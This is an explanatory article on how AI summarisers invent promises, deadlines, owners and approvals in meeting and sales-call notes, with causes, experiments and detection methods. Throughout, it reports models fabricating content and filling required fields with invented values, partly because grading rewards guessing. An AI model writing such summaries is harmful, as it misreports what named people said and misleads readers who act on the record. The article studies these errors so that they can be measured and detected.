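# Fabricated commitments in AI-written summaries

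## What is a fabricated commitment in a summary?

A fabricated commitment is a promise or approval that appears in a summary although nobody gave it in the source material. The problem has grown with AI software that writes up meetings, sales calls and email threads. Assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini for Workspace and Zoom AI Companion now serve millions of business meetings a day, according to *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of the mistakes such assistants make. Organisations increasingly treat what these assistants write as an authoritative record.

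The source is the material being summarised, such as a transcript, thread or document. A commitment is a statement in which a person binds themselves or their organisation to do something, or approves doing it. "Fabricated" means that the summary doesn't match the source, whether or not anyone was dishonest.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. To summarise a call, the software gives the model the transcript along with an instruction, for instance to summarise the call and list the action items. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next token, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole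 summary y, given a source x, is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A summarization model computes the probability of each word from the source and the summary so far. The probability of the whole summary is the product of these word probabilities, none of which measures whether the source supports the finished sentence.

An abstractive summary is written in new sentences, while an extractive one reproduces the most important sentences of the source. In their survey of the field, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) rate abstractive summaries as more prone to invention because rephrasing can introduce false information. An extractive summary can still mislead, for example by leaving out the sentence in which a speaker withdrew an offer, but all of its sentences appear in the source.

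Sentences copied directly from speech make poor summaries, though. *Detecting and Summarizing Action Items in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Purver, Dowding and colleagues, 2007) uses recordings of research meetings. In one of its examples, a rambling utterance, only the words "find out about our human subject" describe the task, so a summarizer has to rewrite it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes involved in rewriting a dialogue. Remarks scattered over many turns become a few connected sentences, and "I" and "you" become named people in the third person. Either change can alter a speaker's meaning.

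### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, where a claim is the smallest part that a reader can check on its own. The source supports a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim, a relation logicians call entailment. Support does not depend on whether the claim is actually true.

A summary can be accurate and still be unfaithful to its source. In an example from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the date came from outside the article. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a factual hallucination, and they defend it where it is accurate and improves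 the summary. That tolerance suits a news digest much better than a record of who agreed to what, since the conversation is often the only place where the agreement could have come from. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that calling something a hallucination always requires some reference for what counts as true. In their summarisation example, that reference is the source alone, and outside knowledge does not override it.

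In summarisation, the division of unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination goes back to Maynez and colleagues, who sorted it by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. Later writers, including Alansari and Luqman, define intrinsic content as content that contradicts the source, and extrinsic content as content the source neither supports nor contradicts. These later definitions are now standard.

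The two tests usually agree, but they can classify the same error differently. Another model's summary of the Goldsmith article described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because both "Khan" and "mayor" come from the article. They also note that the article does not show whether Khan had ever held the office, so the error is extrinsic by the later test.

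### The parts of a commitment

The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances such as promises, pledges and guarantees "commissives". In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle adopted Austin's definition, that their point is "to commit the speaker to a certain course of action", and added that they do so in varying degrees.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition for software agents. It writes a commitment as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, where A owes y the action α once the condition φ holds. Purver and colleagues, who were interested in to-do lists, had annotators mark a task description, an owner, a timeframe and an explicit agreement. Together, these schemes give six questions to ask of any commitment: who owes it, to whom, what they have to do, by when, on what condition, and how firmly they have agreed to it.

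Minutes often leave out the person to whom a commitment is owed. According to Wei and colleagues, only that person, or someone authorised by that person or by the governing policy, may release the promise. A manager's rank alone is not enough. A summary that misidentifies the person owed therefore misleads readers about who can call the task off.

Adding a condition changes the kind of commitment. *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024) distinguishes a base-level commitment, in which x owes it to y to bring about p, from a conditional one, in which x will owe y something only if a stated condition is met. Once the condition is met, a base-level commitment replaces the conditional one. Until then, the action is not due.

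Firmness is the hardest part to identify because it often depends on one small word. In Searle's example, someone who suggests going to the cinema and someone who insists on it have the same aim but express it with different strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, people can firmly promise only what is in the future and under their control. A hedge such as "if my boss signs off" can therefore accurately state what the speaker is able to promise.

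Approvals work a little differently. Searle describes giving permission as removing a restriction on what someone else may do, so the person who approves need not take on any task. The important details are who gave the approval, what it covered, and whether that person had the authority to give it.

A commitment can be spread across several sentences of the source. In an example from Purver and colleagues, one speaker suggests, with interruptions, that a colleague, B, could revise something by Tuesday and send it around. A third person supplies the word "proposal". B mulls over Tuesday aloud and finally says "OK sure sounds good". The summary "B will revise the proposal and send it around by Tuesday" is faithful, though the day is the only part of it that B mentioned. Searching the transcript for matching words therefore cannot establish whether someone made a commitment. People find this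 difficult too. In earlier work on the same collection of meetings, annotators marked whether each utterance was relevant to an action item, and their agreement was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Purver and colleagues marked the four parts of an action item separately, agreement rose to between 0.64 and 0.78.

### One sales call and six kinds of error

The following six-line call is invented. Omar, who buys software for a hospital group, says the renewal quote is over his budget. Dana, who manages his account at the vendor, asks by how much. Omar says about ten per cent, and asks if there is any room on price. Dana answers that she "might be able to look at pricing if legal agrees". Omar mentions that he presents his budget on Friday, and asks for last year's usage figures. Dana's colleague Lena says she will send them.

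The AI-written summary reads: "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday."

Only Dana's name and the subject of pricing stay the same in the summary of her remark. The summary replaces "might be able to" with "will" and drops the condition about legal. It turns "look at pricing", which could have left the price unchanged, into "send revised pricing". It also makes Friday, the day of Omar's budget presentation, Dana's deadline.

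Had the summary read "Dana will look at pricing if legal agrees", it would have contained an overstated commitment, meaning a tentative or conditional offer that the summary turns into a firm promise. The actual sentence goes further, since Dana never offered to send anything. It is a fabricated commitment that grew out of a real remark. The same call can produce each kind of error more or less separately:

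| Error | What a summary of the call might read | Part affected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented promise | "Dana will set up a meeting with Omar's finance team." | The whole commitment | Extrinsic |
| Overstated commitment | "Dana will look at pricing if legal agrees." | Firmness | Intrinsic |
| Dropped condition | "Dana will look at pricing." | Condition, as well as firmness | Intrinsic |
| Wrong owner | "Dana will send the usage figures." | Who owes it | Intrinsic |
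| Invented deadline | "Lena will send the usage figures by Friday." | By when | Extrinsic |
| Invented approval | "Legal has agreed to revised pricing." | Who approved, and what | Intrinsic |

Dropping a condition can create an intrinsic hallucination, although Ramnath and colleagues class missing details as incompleteness, separate from hallucination. "Dana might be able to look at pricing" would only be incomplete, because it keeps her hedge. But "she will if legal agrees" does not entail "she will", so a summary that drops both the hedge and the condition makes a claim that Dana's own words contradict. Overstatement is intrinsic for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a checker that treats them as the same will accept "might" and "will" as equivalent.

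The invented approval is an intrinsic error because Dana said "if", treating legal's agreement as undecided. If the summary had recorded an approval from Omar's finance director, whom nobody mentioned, the error would be extrinsic.

The two definitions disagree about the deadline. By the current test the error is extrinsic, because no line of the call rules out Friday for the usage figures. By the 2020 test it is intrinsic, because the word "Friday" came from the transcript and the model attached it to the wrong event. When applying the current test, it is more useful to ask whether a particular line conflicts with the claim than to treat the whole transcript as the evidence. One could argue that a transcript is a complete record of what people said, so any promise missing from it contradicts it, but then no fabricated promise would ever be extrinsic and the distinction would not help classify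 them.

Current systems make these errors without anyone planting them. Khairy and colleagues asked three OpenAI models questions about 20 meeting transcripts and used a language model to sort the 1,049 faulty answers into categories. In 109 cases, the assistant fabricated or over-specified action items by inferring tasks, owners or due dates from general discussion. Another 141 overstated finality by presenting a tentative discussion as a decision, and 168 named the wrong speaker. These counts can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur in everyday use, because the study deliberately looked for weak spots and tested answers to questions rather than full summaries.

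Ramnath and colleagues add an easily missed error called viewpoint distortion, in which a summary presents what a speaker said as fact. "Lena will send the usage figures" is a minor example, since "Lena said she would send the usage figures" would be strictly correct. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem when summarizing, for example, a conversation between a bank's agent and a client. Attributing a commitment to its speaker is useful because it reminds the reader that there is a statement to check.

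### Why a false commitment differs from other false details

Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the detective's list has to match what is in the cart, whereas the cart has to match the shopper's list. If the man buys pork chops and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but a shopper who brings home the wrong meat can't fix his mistake by changing his.

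A meeting summary records what people said, but readers also use its action items to decide what to do. If Omar reads that revised pricing is coming by Friday, he might leave a gap in his budget for it or stop talking to a competitor. A wrong attendance figure in the same summary would probably do no harm before someone corrected it. Readers also look at the action items first. User studies that Purver and colleagues cite found that participants rank them among a meeting's most important outputs.

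*Governing Governance* (2017) describes an ordinary commitment as one in which the person owed expects something to happen, and the person who owes it knows about that expectation. This arrangement makes promises useful, but a fabricated commitment creates only the expectation. Omar is waiting, and unless Dana reads the summary closely, she doesn't know he is.

A promise exists only because a particular person made it, so a fabricated one is a false report of what a named person did. It also attributes an intention to that person, since to promise is to express an intention to act. A wrong revenue figure, by contrast, misdescribes a company, and anyone with the accounts can correct it. When Friday passes with no new price, Omar will think that Dana broke her word, whatever the legal position, and she will have to go back to the transcript to show that she never gave it.

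## Why does a summariser write down a promise that nobody made?

A meeting assistant produces its notes in stages. One program turns the recording into text and labels the speakers. A language model then condenses the text and sorts it under headings, and for a long meeting it may work from partial summaries it wrote earlier. Any of these stages can introduce an error into a sentence like "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday". The clearest experimental evidence is that some models that state in free prose that information is missing will make it up when a form requires an entry. Explanations based on how the model was trained are harder to test on summaries, and most are still only plausible.

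### From recording to transcript

A speech recogniser can write words that nobody spoke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on audio without speech. The large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97% of 600 clips of music. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model conditioned on the sound. When the sound carries little information, the model writes text that is likely in general.

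Zolkepli also searched real recordings for two signs of failure: words where a voice detector found no speech, and long runs of one repeated token. The search flagged 2.94% of clips from AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, and 0.01% of clips of carefully prepared read speech. These figures exclude every other kind of mistake. They are also little help in judging the risk of invented promises, because the phrases Whisper invents come from a limited stock, such as "thank you for watching". A burst of noise that hid the word "might" would do more damage in Dana's call than a pause, which is unlikely to produce a whole sentence about pricing.

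Errors in speaker labels can produce a false promise more directly. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how recognisers join a short remark by one person to a longer one by another and give both a single label. Suppose Omar asks for the usage figures, Lena offers to send them, and the software labels both remarks as Omar's. The transcript would then show Omar offering to send the figures he had asked for. Because this makes no sense, a language model might instead name the likeliest sender, Dana, who manages his account. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that summarising models can compensate for some errors in transcription and attribution. That helps them capture the general drift of a meeting, but a plausible correction can still assign a task to the wrong person.

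*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recent systems name the right owner of a task. The researchers, who work at the notetaking company Otter.ai, generated fictional organisations with meetings, emails and slides, so they knew who had taken on each task. On 238 test meetings, a pipeline of OpenAI models scored 0.485 out of 1 for owners with only the audio, and 0.690 when it also had voice samples, participants' names and workplace documents. Under stricter scoring, which gave no credit for partly correct names, the same extra information raised a Google pipeline's score from 0.069 to 0.630.

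In some of the audio-only failures, the system didn't find a name. Without a participant list, it has to guess names from what people call each other, and in one case it wrote "Bevan" for someone called Devon Ashby. Even with the extra material, both pipelines often named the wrong owner. The meetings were synthetic, so the scores may not match those on real calls.

### How compression loses a hedge

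A model shortening "Dana might be able to look at pricing if legal agrees" may cut the hedge and the condition, because the sentence stays fluent and keeps its subject without them. Khairy and colleagues found a related error, which they call overconfident paraphrase, where the assistant turns a vague remark, such as one that depends on the word "this", into a definite claim.

An older system shows how separate remarks can also merge. In *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts*, Golia and Kalita (2023) first used a classifier to label each sentence as containing an action item or not. A yes-or-no label can't record that a speaker only might do something. Because an action-item sentence often makes little sense alone, the system then summarised it together with the three sentences before it and the two after it. In their example, "you need to do that before the next meeting"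 became a clear statement that Jake needs to fix a menu button on the website.

If each of the call's six lines counts as one sentence, that window around Dana's remark would cover the entire call. The text that the model condenses into a statement of Dana's task would then include both Omar's Friday presentation and Lena's offer to send something. "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" contains a piece of each. Newer models can read the whole transcript at once, so their input includes the same pieces. This explanation of how such sentences arise is conjecture. Golia and Kalita scored their summaries by how close in meaning they were to human-written ones, a measure that doesn't single out a lost condition.

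### Headings with nothing to put under them

Suppose nobody on the call offered to do anything, but the summary template still has an "Action items" heading. "None" is only one of many ways the text could continue after that heading.

Developers have run into this problem. In an example from *FECT* (2025), a study of contact-centre transcripts, the software prompted a model to say what the customer had called about. The transcript contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the customer had called about the management system. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that when a system for hospitals in Taiwan arranged vital signs into a fixed structure, it sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers dropped that function. Neither case shows whether the format caused the error, because nobody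 ran the same input without it.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested what models do when there is nothing to report. They used two existing collections of documents, one of news articles and one of conversations such as project meetings and sales calls. GPT-4o had written the documents around planted facts, which the study calls insights. One planted fact was that a sales representative and a customer agreed to a demonstration the following Tuesday. Belem and colleagues grouped the documents into sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 and asked five models to list, in bullet points, everything in a set about a given subtopic. Another model compared each bullet point with the planted facts, and any that matched none of them counted as hallucinated.

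By that measure, the average share of hallucinated content ran from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents. Adding documents changed the share by about five percentage points for most models. The researchers checked more than 700 bullets by hand and found that most of the errors were generic, repetitive or off the subtopic, and often true. In the news summaries, fabrication made up between 0% and 9% of each model's errors, and subtler distortions, such as turning one person's opinion into a general claim, made up between 9% and 36%. The researchers counted partial matches as correct, and a stricter count would have moved the conversation results by up to 30 points.

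To test how models handle an absent topic, Belem and colleagues paired 250 sets of documents with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that no document discussed. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly giving the "No insights found" response in 71% of the news cases. The models gave this response less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations.

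All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The study also offered the way out in every case, so it can't show how much difference the offer made. Two later experiments varied whether the way out was offered.

*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) gave GPT-5 a seventh-century letter of political advice and asked it to extract evidence that the letter advocated bicameralism, a legislature with two chambers. The letter contains no such evidence. Some prompts asked for 0 to 10 items and others for 1 to 10, and half of each kind added that the model could say "There is no evidence for that!" Each version ran 50 times. Without the added sentence, GPT-5 returned an average of 7.4 items when the minimum was one and 5.3 when it was zero. With the sentence, it returned 0.2 when the minimum was one and none when it was zero. Telling the model that it could report no evidence reduced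 the number of items far more than allowing an empty list did. The items were irrelevant material with strained arguments attached, much as a summary might turn Dana's "might" into a task.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests the effect of answer format. Usman told thirteen models about a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, then asked what people were saying. The models saw none of the replies, so any concrete description of them had to be invented. Usman varied only the form of the answer, which was free prose, a set of data fields that could be marked as lacking evidence, or a set of fields that all required a value.

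| Model | Free prose | Fields with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

*Share of answers that invented a public reaction, from Usman's experiment.*

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the form most clearly, since it had almost always admitted the gap in prose. Haiku scored zero because it refused to fill in the form at all, which would look like a crash to the software waiting for the data. Opus also refused in most cases. The form made the smaller models' already bad results only slightly worse, and most of these models ignored the way out.

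Some software enforces an output format by blocking any token that would break it, so the model cannot write a refusal. Usman ran five of the open-weight models this way, and they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of cases. They did no better when the permitted tokens included one for insufficient evidence.

A second set of inputs, closer to a sales call, consisted of support tickets that gave details such as priority and call length but noted that nobody had transcribed the call. When the form required choosing the customer's mood from a fixed list, GPT-5.5 invented one in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". When the same form required a quotation from the customer, it never invented one and wrote that none was available. Only the text field had room for that remark. The three Claude models invented nothing in this test, although Sonnet had invented something in 90% of the cases about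 the social media post.

These two experiments show that the answer format can cause fabrication. Neither involved action items, and both used artificial inputs. But a required "Due date" field resembles the required mood field, because a summariser that must enter a calendar date can't record that Dana didn't give one.

### Summaries made from other summaries

Golia and Kalita's system summarised each section of a long meeting separately and added the section's action items. It then passed the combined text through the same model, which no longer had the speakers' own words. If a section summary wrongly includes "Dana will look at pricing", the final summary can be faithful to its input and still misreport the meeting.

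How often this happens is less clear. Belem and colleagues suggest that summarising documents one at a time might reduce errors, though they didn't try it. Porada and colleagues gave each system its own notes from earlier meetings, and the scores for naming owners barely changed, rising from 0.485 to 0.504 for the OpenAI pipeline and from 0.069 to 0.071 for Google's. In Devon Ashby's case, the system replaced "Bevan" with "Devin", which was also wrong. The earlier notes did little to correct the systems' mistakes, but the researchers didn't test whether a false promise in one set of notes reappears in the next. The same question arises for AI agents that repeatedly summarise their own work.

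### What a model learns from example summaries

Developers have often trained summarisation models on pairs of a source x and a human-written reference summary y. Training reduces the loss −log P(y | x), which makes the reference more probable exactly as written. If a minute-taker added a deadline that people had agreed on outside the meeting, training makes that deadline more probable too, even though nothing in the transcript supports it. From many such examples, a model could learn to add details that the source doesn't support.

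Human-written summaries also contain unsupported details. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language medical summaries written by human experts, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries written by language models. The two groups came from different datasets, and the experts had probably added background to help lay readers. The comparison shows that reference summaries can be unfaithful, but not how learning from them affects a model.

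The reference summaries may also train a model to produce action items. Many work meetings end with someone agreeing to do something, and Golia and Kalita remark that the reference summaries in dialogue datasets are "naturally action-item driven, to some extent". A model trained on enough of these is likely to begin an entry under "Action items" with "Dana will send", whatever Dana said. *FECT* offers a similar guess about its voicemail, that the model treated it as an ordinary conversation because such calls are probably rare in training data.

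The closest controlled test of this idea comes from speech recognition. Developers usually cut their training recordings to the parts where someone speaks, so a recogniser is trained on almost no examples where the correct output is blank. Zolkepli retrained Whisper with clips that contained no speech. In 33 matched pairs of models, one model in each pair was also trained on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The extra recordings reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recognition of genuine phrases in 32. The best model produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%. Training examples can therefore change whether a model leaves its output blank. The equivalent experiment for meeting summaries would vary how many of the training meetings end without tasks.

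### Does grading reward a guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to the statistics of training and to the way developers grade their models. Their argument begins with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one. In its simplest form, their result is:

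err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate when someone uses the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that is normally small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that wasn't trained on the date can't tell it from the wrong ones. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

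Little of this applies to Dana's call, because the transcript contains what the model needs. The inequality still holds when the input is a transcript, but it implies a high error rate only for a model that can't tell supported statements from unsupported ones. In a closer example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model being poor at the task. If they are right, better models should overstate fewer commitments.

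The second half of the argument concerns what happens after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. The expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of nine points, t is 0.9, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

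When a summariser writing prose is unsure what Dana offered, it can keep her "might" or leave the subject out. Whether that lowers its score depends on the grader. Counting how many of the expected tasks appear in the summary rewards doubtful additions, while counting unsupported claims discourages them. None of the ten benchmarks is a dedicated summarisation test, so the argument covers prose summaries only if a habit of guessing on exam questions spreads to other work, which the paper doesn't test. The argument fits a form much better, since "Due date" is a factual question that can be left blank.

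Even there, Usman's results don't fit well. A general habit of guessing should have shown up in GPT-5.5's prose too, but the model invented a reaction almost exclusively when the form required one. Usman suggests that developers train models to follow a format strictly but treat admitting ignorance as only a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. This is also a conjecture, since the experiment varied the format and not the training.

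Grading by people may add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites, alongside Kalai and colleagues' account, the finding that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, a preference that models can learn when developers train them on ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding length and confidence pushes models towards detailed fabrications. A full list of tasks might well please a rater more than a correct "None". Belem and colleagues noticed that models asked for at most 300 words wrote up to 200 words more than the planted facts needed. They suspected that this padding increases hallucination, but their check measured only length.

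Some newer tests give credit for a blank. *ExtractBench* (2026), which scores systems on extracting fields from business documents, counts an empty field as correct if the document has no value for it. Suppose a system estimates a probability q that a deadline exists, and a probability r that it would identify the deadline correctly if so. A guess is then right with probability q × r, and a blank with probability 1 − q. If q is 1/2, a blank is at least as likely to be correct as a guess. But if a deadline certainly exists and is hard to make out, the system still has an incentive to guess, because *ExtractBench* scores a wrong date and a blank the same.

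## How is an invented statement in a summary detected and counted?

In the standard procedure, a human or software checker splits the summary into claims, finds the part of the source that bears on each claim, decides whether the source entails the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. The score depends heavily on how much inference the checker allows. In the same summary of Dana's call, a lenient checker can find one unsupported claim in five and a strict one can find three.

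### Splitting, searching and adding up

"Dana will send revised pricing by Friday" is one sentence but contains three claims: that Dana will send something, that it is revised pricing, and that it will come by Friday. A single verdict on the sentence wouldn't show which of these is wrong. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), a study of how to evaluate the memory of AI agents, prompts a model to put exactly one factual claim in each item and to replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. But if the model replaces "she" with "Dana" where the summary was referring to Lena, the software will check a claim that isn't in the summary.

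A checker can read a six-line call in full, but many detectors split longer sources into pieces. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) uses separate windows of 320 tokens, and Goswami and Kurra acknowledge that their detector can't detect an inconsistency that spans two windows. If a speaker makes an offer in one window and withdraws it in another, a checker that finds only the offer will accept the promise. Goswami and Kurra blame these windows for their detector's weaker results on dialogue.

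The simplest score is the claim-level rate:

claim-level rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims

The measured rate of fabrication depends on the denominator. Suppose a summary makes twelve claims, two of which are commitments, and the only unsupported claim is an invented commitment. The rate is about 8% of all claims or 50% of commitments.

A reader may care more about whether a summary contains any error at all. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one is:

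1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each statement in a summary independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 21.5% of 12-statement summaries will contain at least one error. A vendor could still truthfully describe such a system as 98% accurate, because 98% of its statements are correct.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one wrong speaker label can make every claim about that speaker wrong. If 2% of claims are wrong and each summary has twelve claims, the share of summaries containing an error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in the faulty summaries is wrong, or as high as 24%, if no summary has more than one error. Counting faulty summaries directly is therefore safer than calculating their number from the claim-level rate.

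### Why word overlap is a poor test

Many studies of summarisation report scores that are calculated without comparing the summary to its source. ROUGE, the most common, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. If the person wrote "Dana might look at pricing if legal agrees" and the system writes "will" instead of "might", its summary still matches seven of the eight words.

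Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, tested how well such metrics track errors in meeting summaries. They took 35 transcripts from QMSum, a collection of academic, product-design and parliamentary committee meetings, and had four graduate students mark the errors in summaries by five models. They then correlated the marks with the metrics' scores for one of the models, an older system called LED. A good metric's score should fall when an error is present, so the correlation should be negative.

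Scores on three versions of ROUGE were almost unrelated to the severity of hallucination, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.10. Scores on BLEU, another overlap measure, tended to be higher when hallucination was more severe, with a correlation of 0.35. ROUGE was better at detecting missing information, with a correlation of up to −0.40, and events in the wrong order, with up to −0.46. In about a third of all pairings of a metric with an error type, the score either barely changed as the error got worse or improved.

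The individual correlations are rough because they are based on only 35 summaries. But the main result agrees with earlier work on news by Maynez and colleagues. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) reports that they found ROUGE scores don't correlate with faithfulness.

### Entailment models and question-answering checks

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues first applied such models to summaries in 2019 and found that models trained on the standard data transferred poorly to this task. FactCC, which followed in 2020, labels each summary sentence as entailed or not. Its developers trained it on artificial errors, made by swapping names or inserting negations.

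SummaC, from 2022, traced many of the earlier failures to a mismatch of length. Entailment models had learned from pairs of sentences, but developers were asking them to judge whole documents. SummaC compares the summary with the source one pair of sentences at a time. In its simplest form, the score of a summary sentence c is the best support that any single source sentence s gives it:

score(c) = maxₛ P(s entails c)

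The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. This average can hide an invented promise, because a summary with eleven fully supported sentences and one fabrication still scores about 0.92.

Taking the best single source sentence can also give a faithful summary a low score. In the example from Purver and colleagues, B's agreement to revise the proposal emerged from several people's remarks, and no single remark entails it. A summary that correctly reports this agreement would therefore score low, just as it should for the invented claim that Dana will send revised pricing, which no line of her call entails. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* adds that entailment methods can miss a hallucination that stays on the source's topic, as an invented promise usually does.

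Question-answering checks, such as QAGS and FEQA from 2020, turn the summary into questions, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. Goswami and Kurra report that these checks follow human judgements better than word overlap does. But they can miss an invented promise. A program might turn the summary's sentence about Dana into "When will Dana send revised pricing?" That question already includes the claim that she will send it, and software searching the transcript for a date would probably return "Friday", which matches the summary.

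Kirstein and colleagues saw signs of this weakness in QuestEval, which generates questions from both the source and the summary. Its scores also tended to rise as hallucinations became more severe (a correlation of 0.34), and they suggest that its questions weren't rigorous enough to expose invented details. "Did Dana agree to send revised pricing?" would be a better question, but asking it amounts to an entailment check.

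Recent detectors still use entailment. Goswami and Kurra combined two off-the-shelf entailment models with simple word statistics and tested the result on HaluEval, a benchmark of faithful and hallucinated texts. Their detector caught 85% of the hallucinated summaries, and 71% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. When it skipped the cases where it was least confident, about a tenth of the total, the 71% rose to 80%.

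MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, scores 72.1% on AggreFact, a collection of news summaries, according to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026). That figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed, so guessing would score 50%. Researchers still use the older SummaC collection too, and *Thomson* (2026) tests models on 1,650 items from it.

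### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that receives the source, the summary and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It can read the whole transcript at once, so it can interpret B's "OK sure" together with the remarks before it.

*LongNovel* (2026) tested several judges on summaries of long stretches of novels. Half of the summaries contained errors. Some of these errors were mistakes that language models made naturally, and the researchers had other models insert the rest into human-written summaries. The table shows some of the results beside those of *HALT-RAG*.

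| Detector | Material | Flawed texts caught | Faithful texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT-RAG | HaluEval summaries | 85% | 66% |
| HALT-RAG | HaluEval dialogue | 78% | 68% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Novels, 16,000 tokens | 2% | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Novels, 16,000 tokens | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | Novels, 16,000 tokens | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Novels, 16,000 tokens | 73% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Novels, 100,000 tokens | 68% | 66% |
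| GPT-5.2 | Novels, 100,000 tokens | 78% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Novels, 100,000 tokens | 82% | 84% |

*Results from LongNovel and from Goswami and Kurra. The pass rates for HALT-RAG follow from its published precision, recall and accuracy.*

MiniCheck passed almost everything, so a detector that does fairly well on news can be useless on longer material. The three general-purpose models did much better, but at these two lengths they still missed between 18% and 32% of the flawed summaries. Small differences between them mean little, since there were only 100 summaries at the greatest length. Newer models may do better, and results from novels may not apply to sales calls, which are very different.

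One of the failures closely resembles the error about Friday, because a wrong number in the summary appears in the source, just as "Friday" appears in Dana's call. According to the summary, an emperor put down a rebellion with 70,000 troops. In the novel he took 40,000, and the 70,000 belonged to a different army sent elsewhere. DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary full marks and found no hallucination.

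Judges also find some errors much more easily than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the cases where a summary changed the order of events. *LongNovel* has no category for lost hedges, such as "might" becoming "will", so it doesn't measure how often these judges would notice them.

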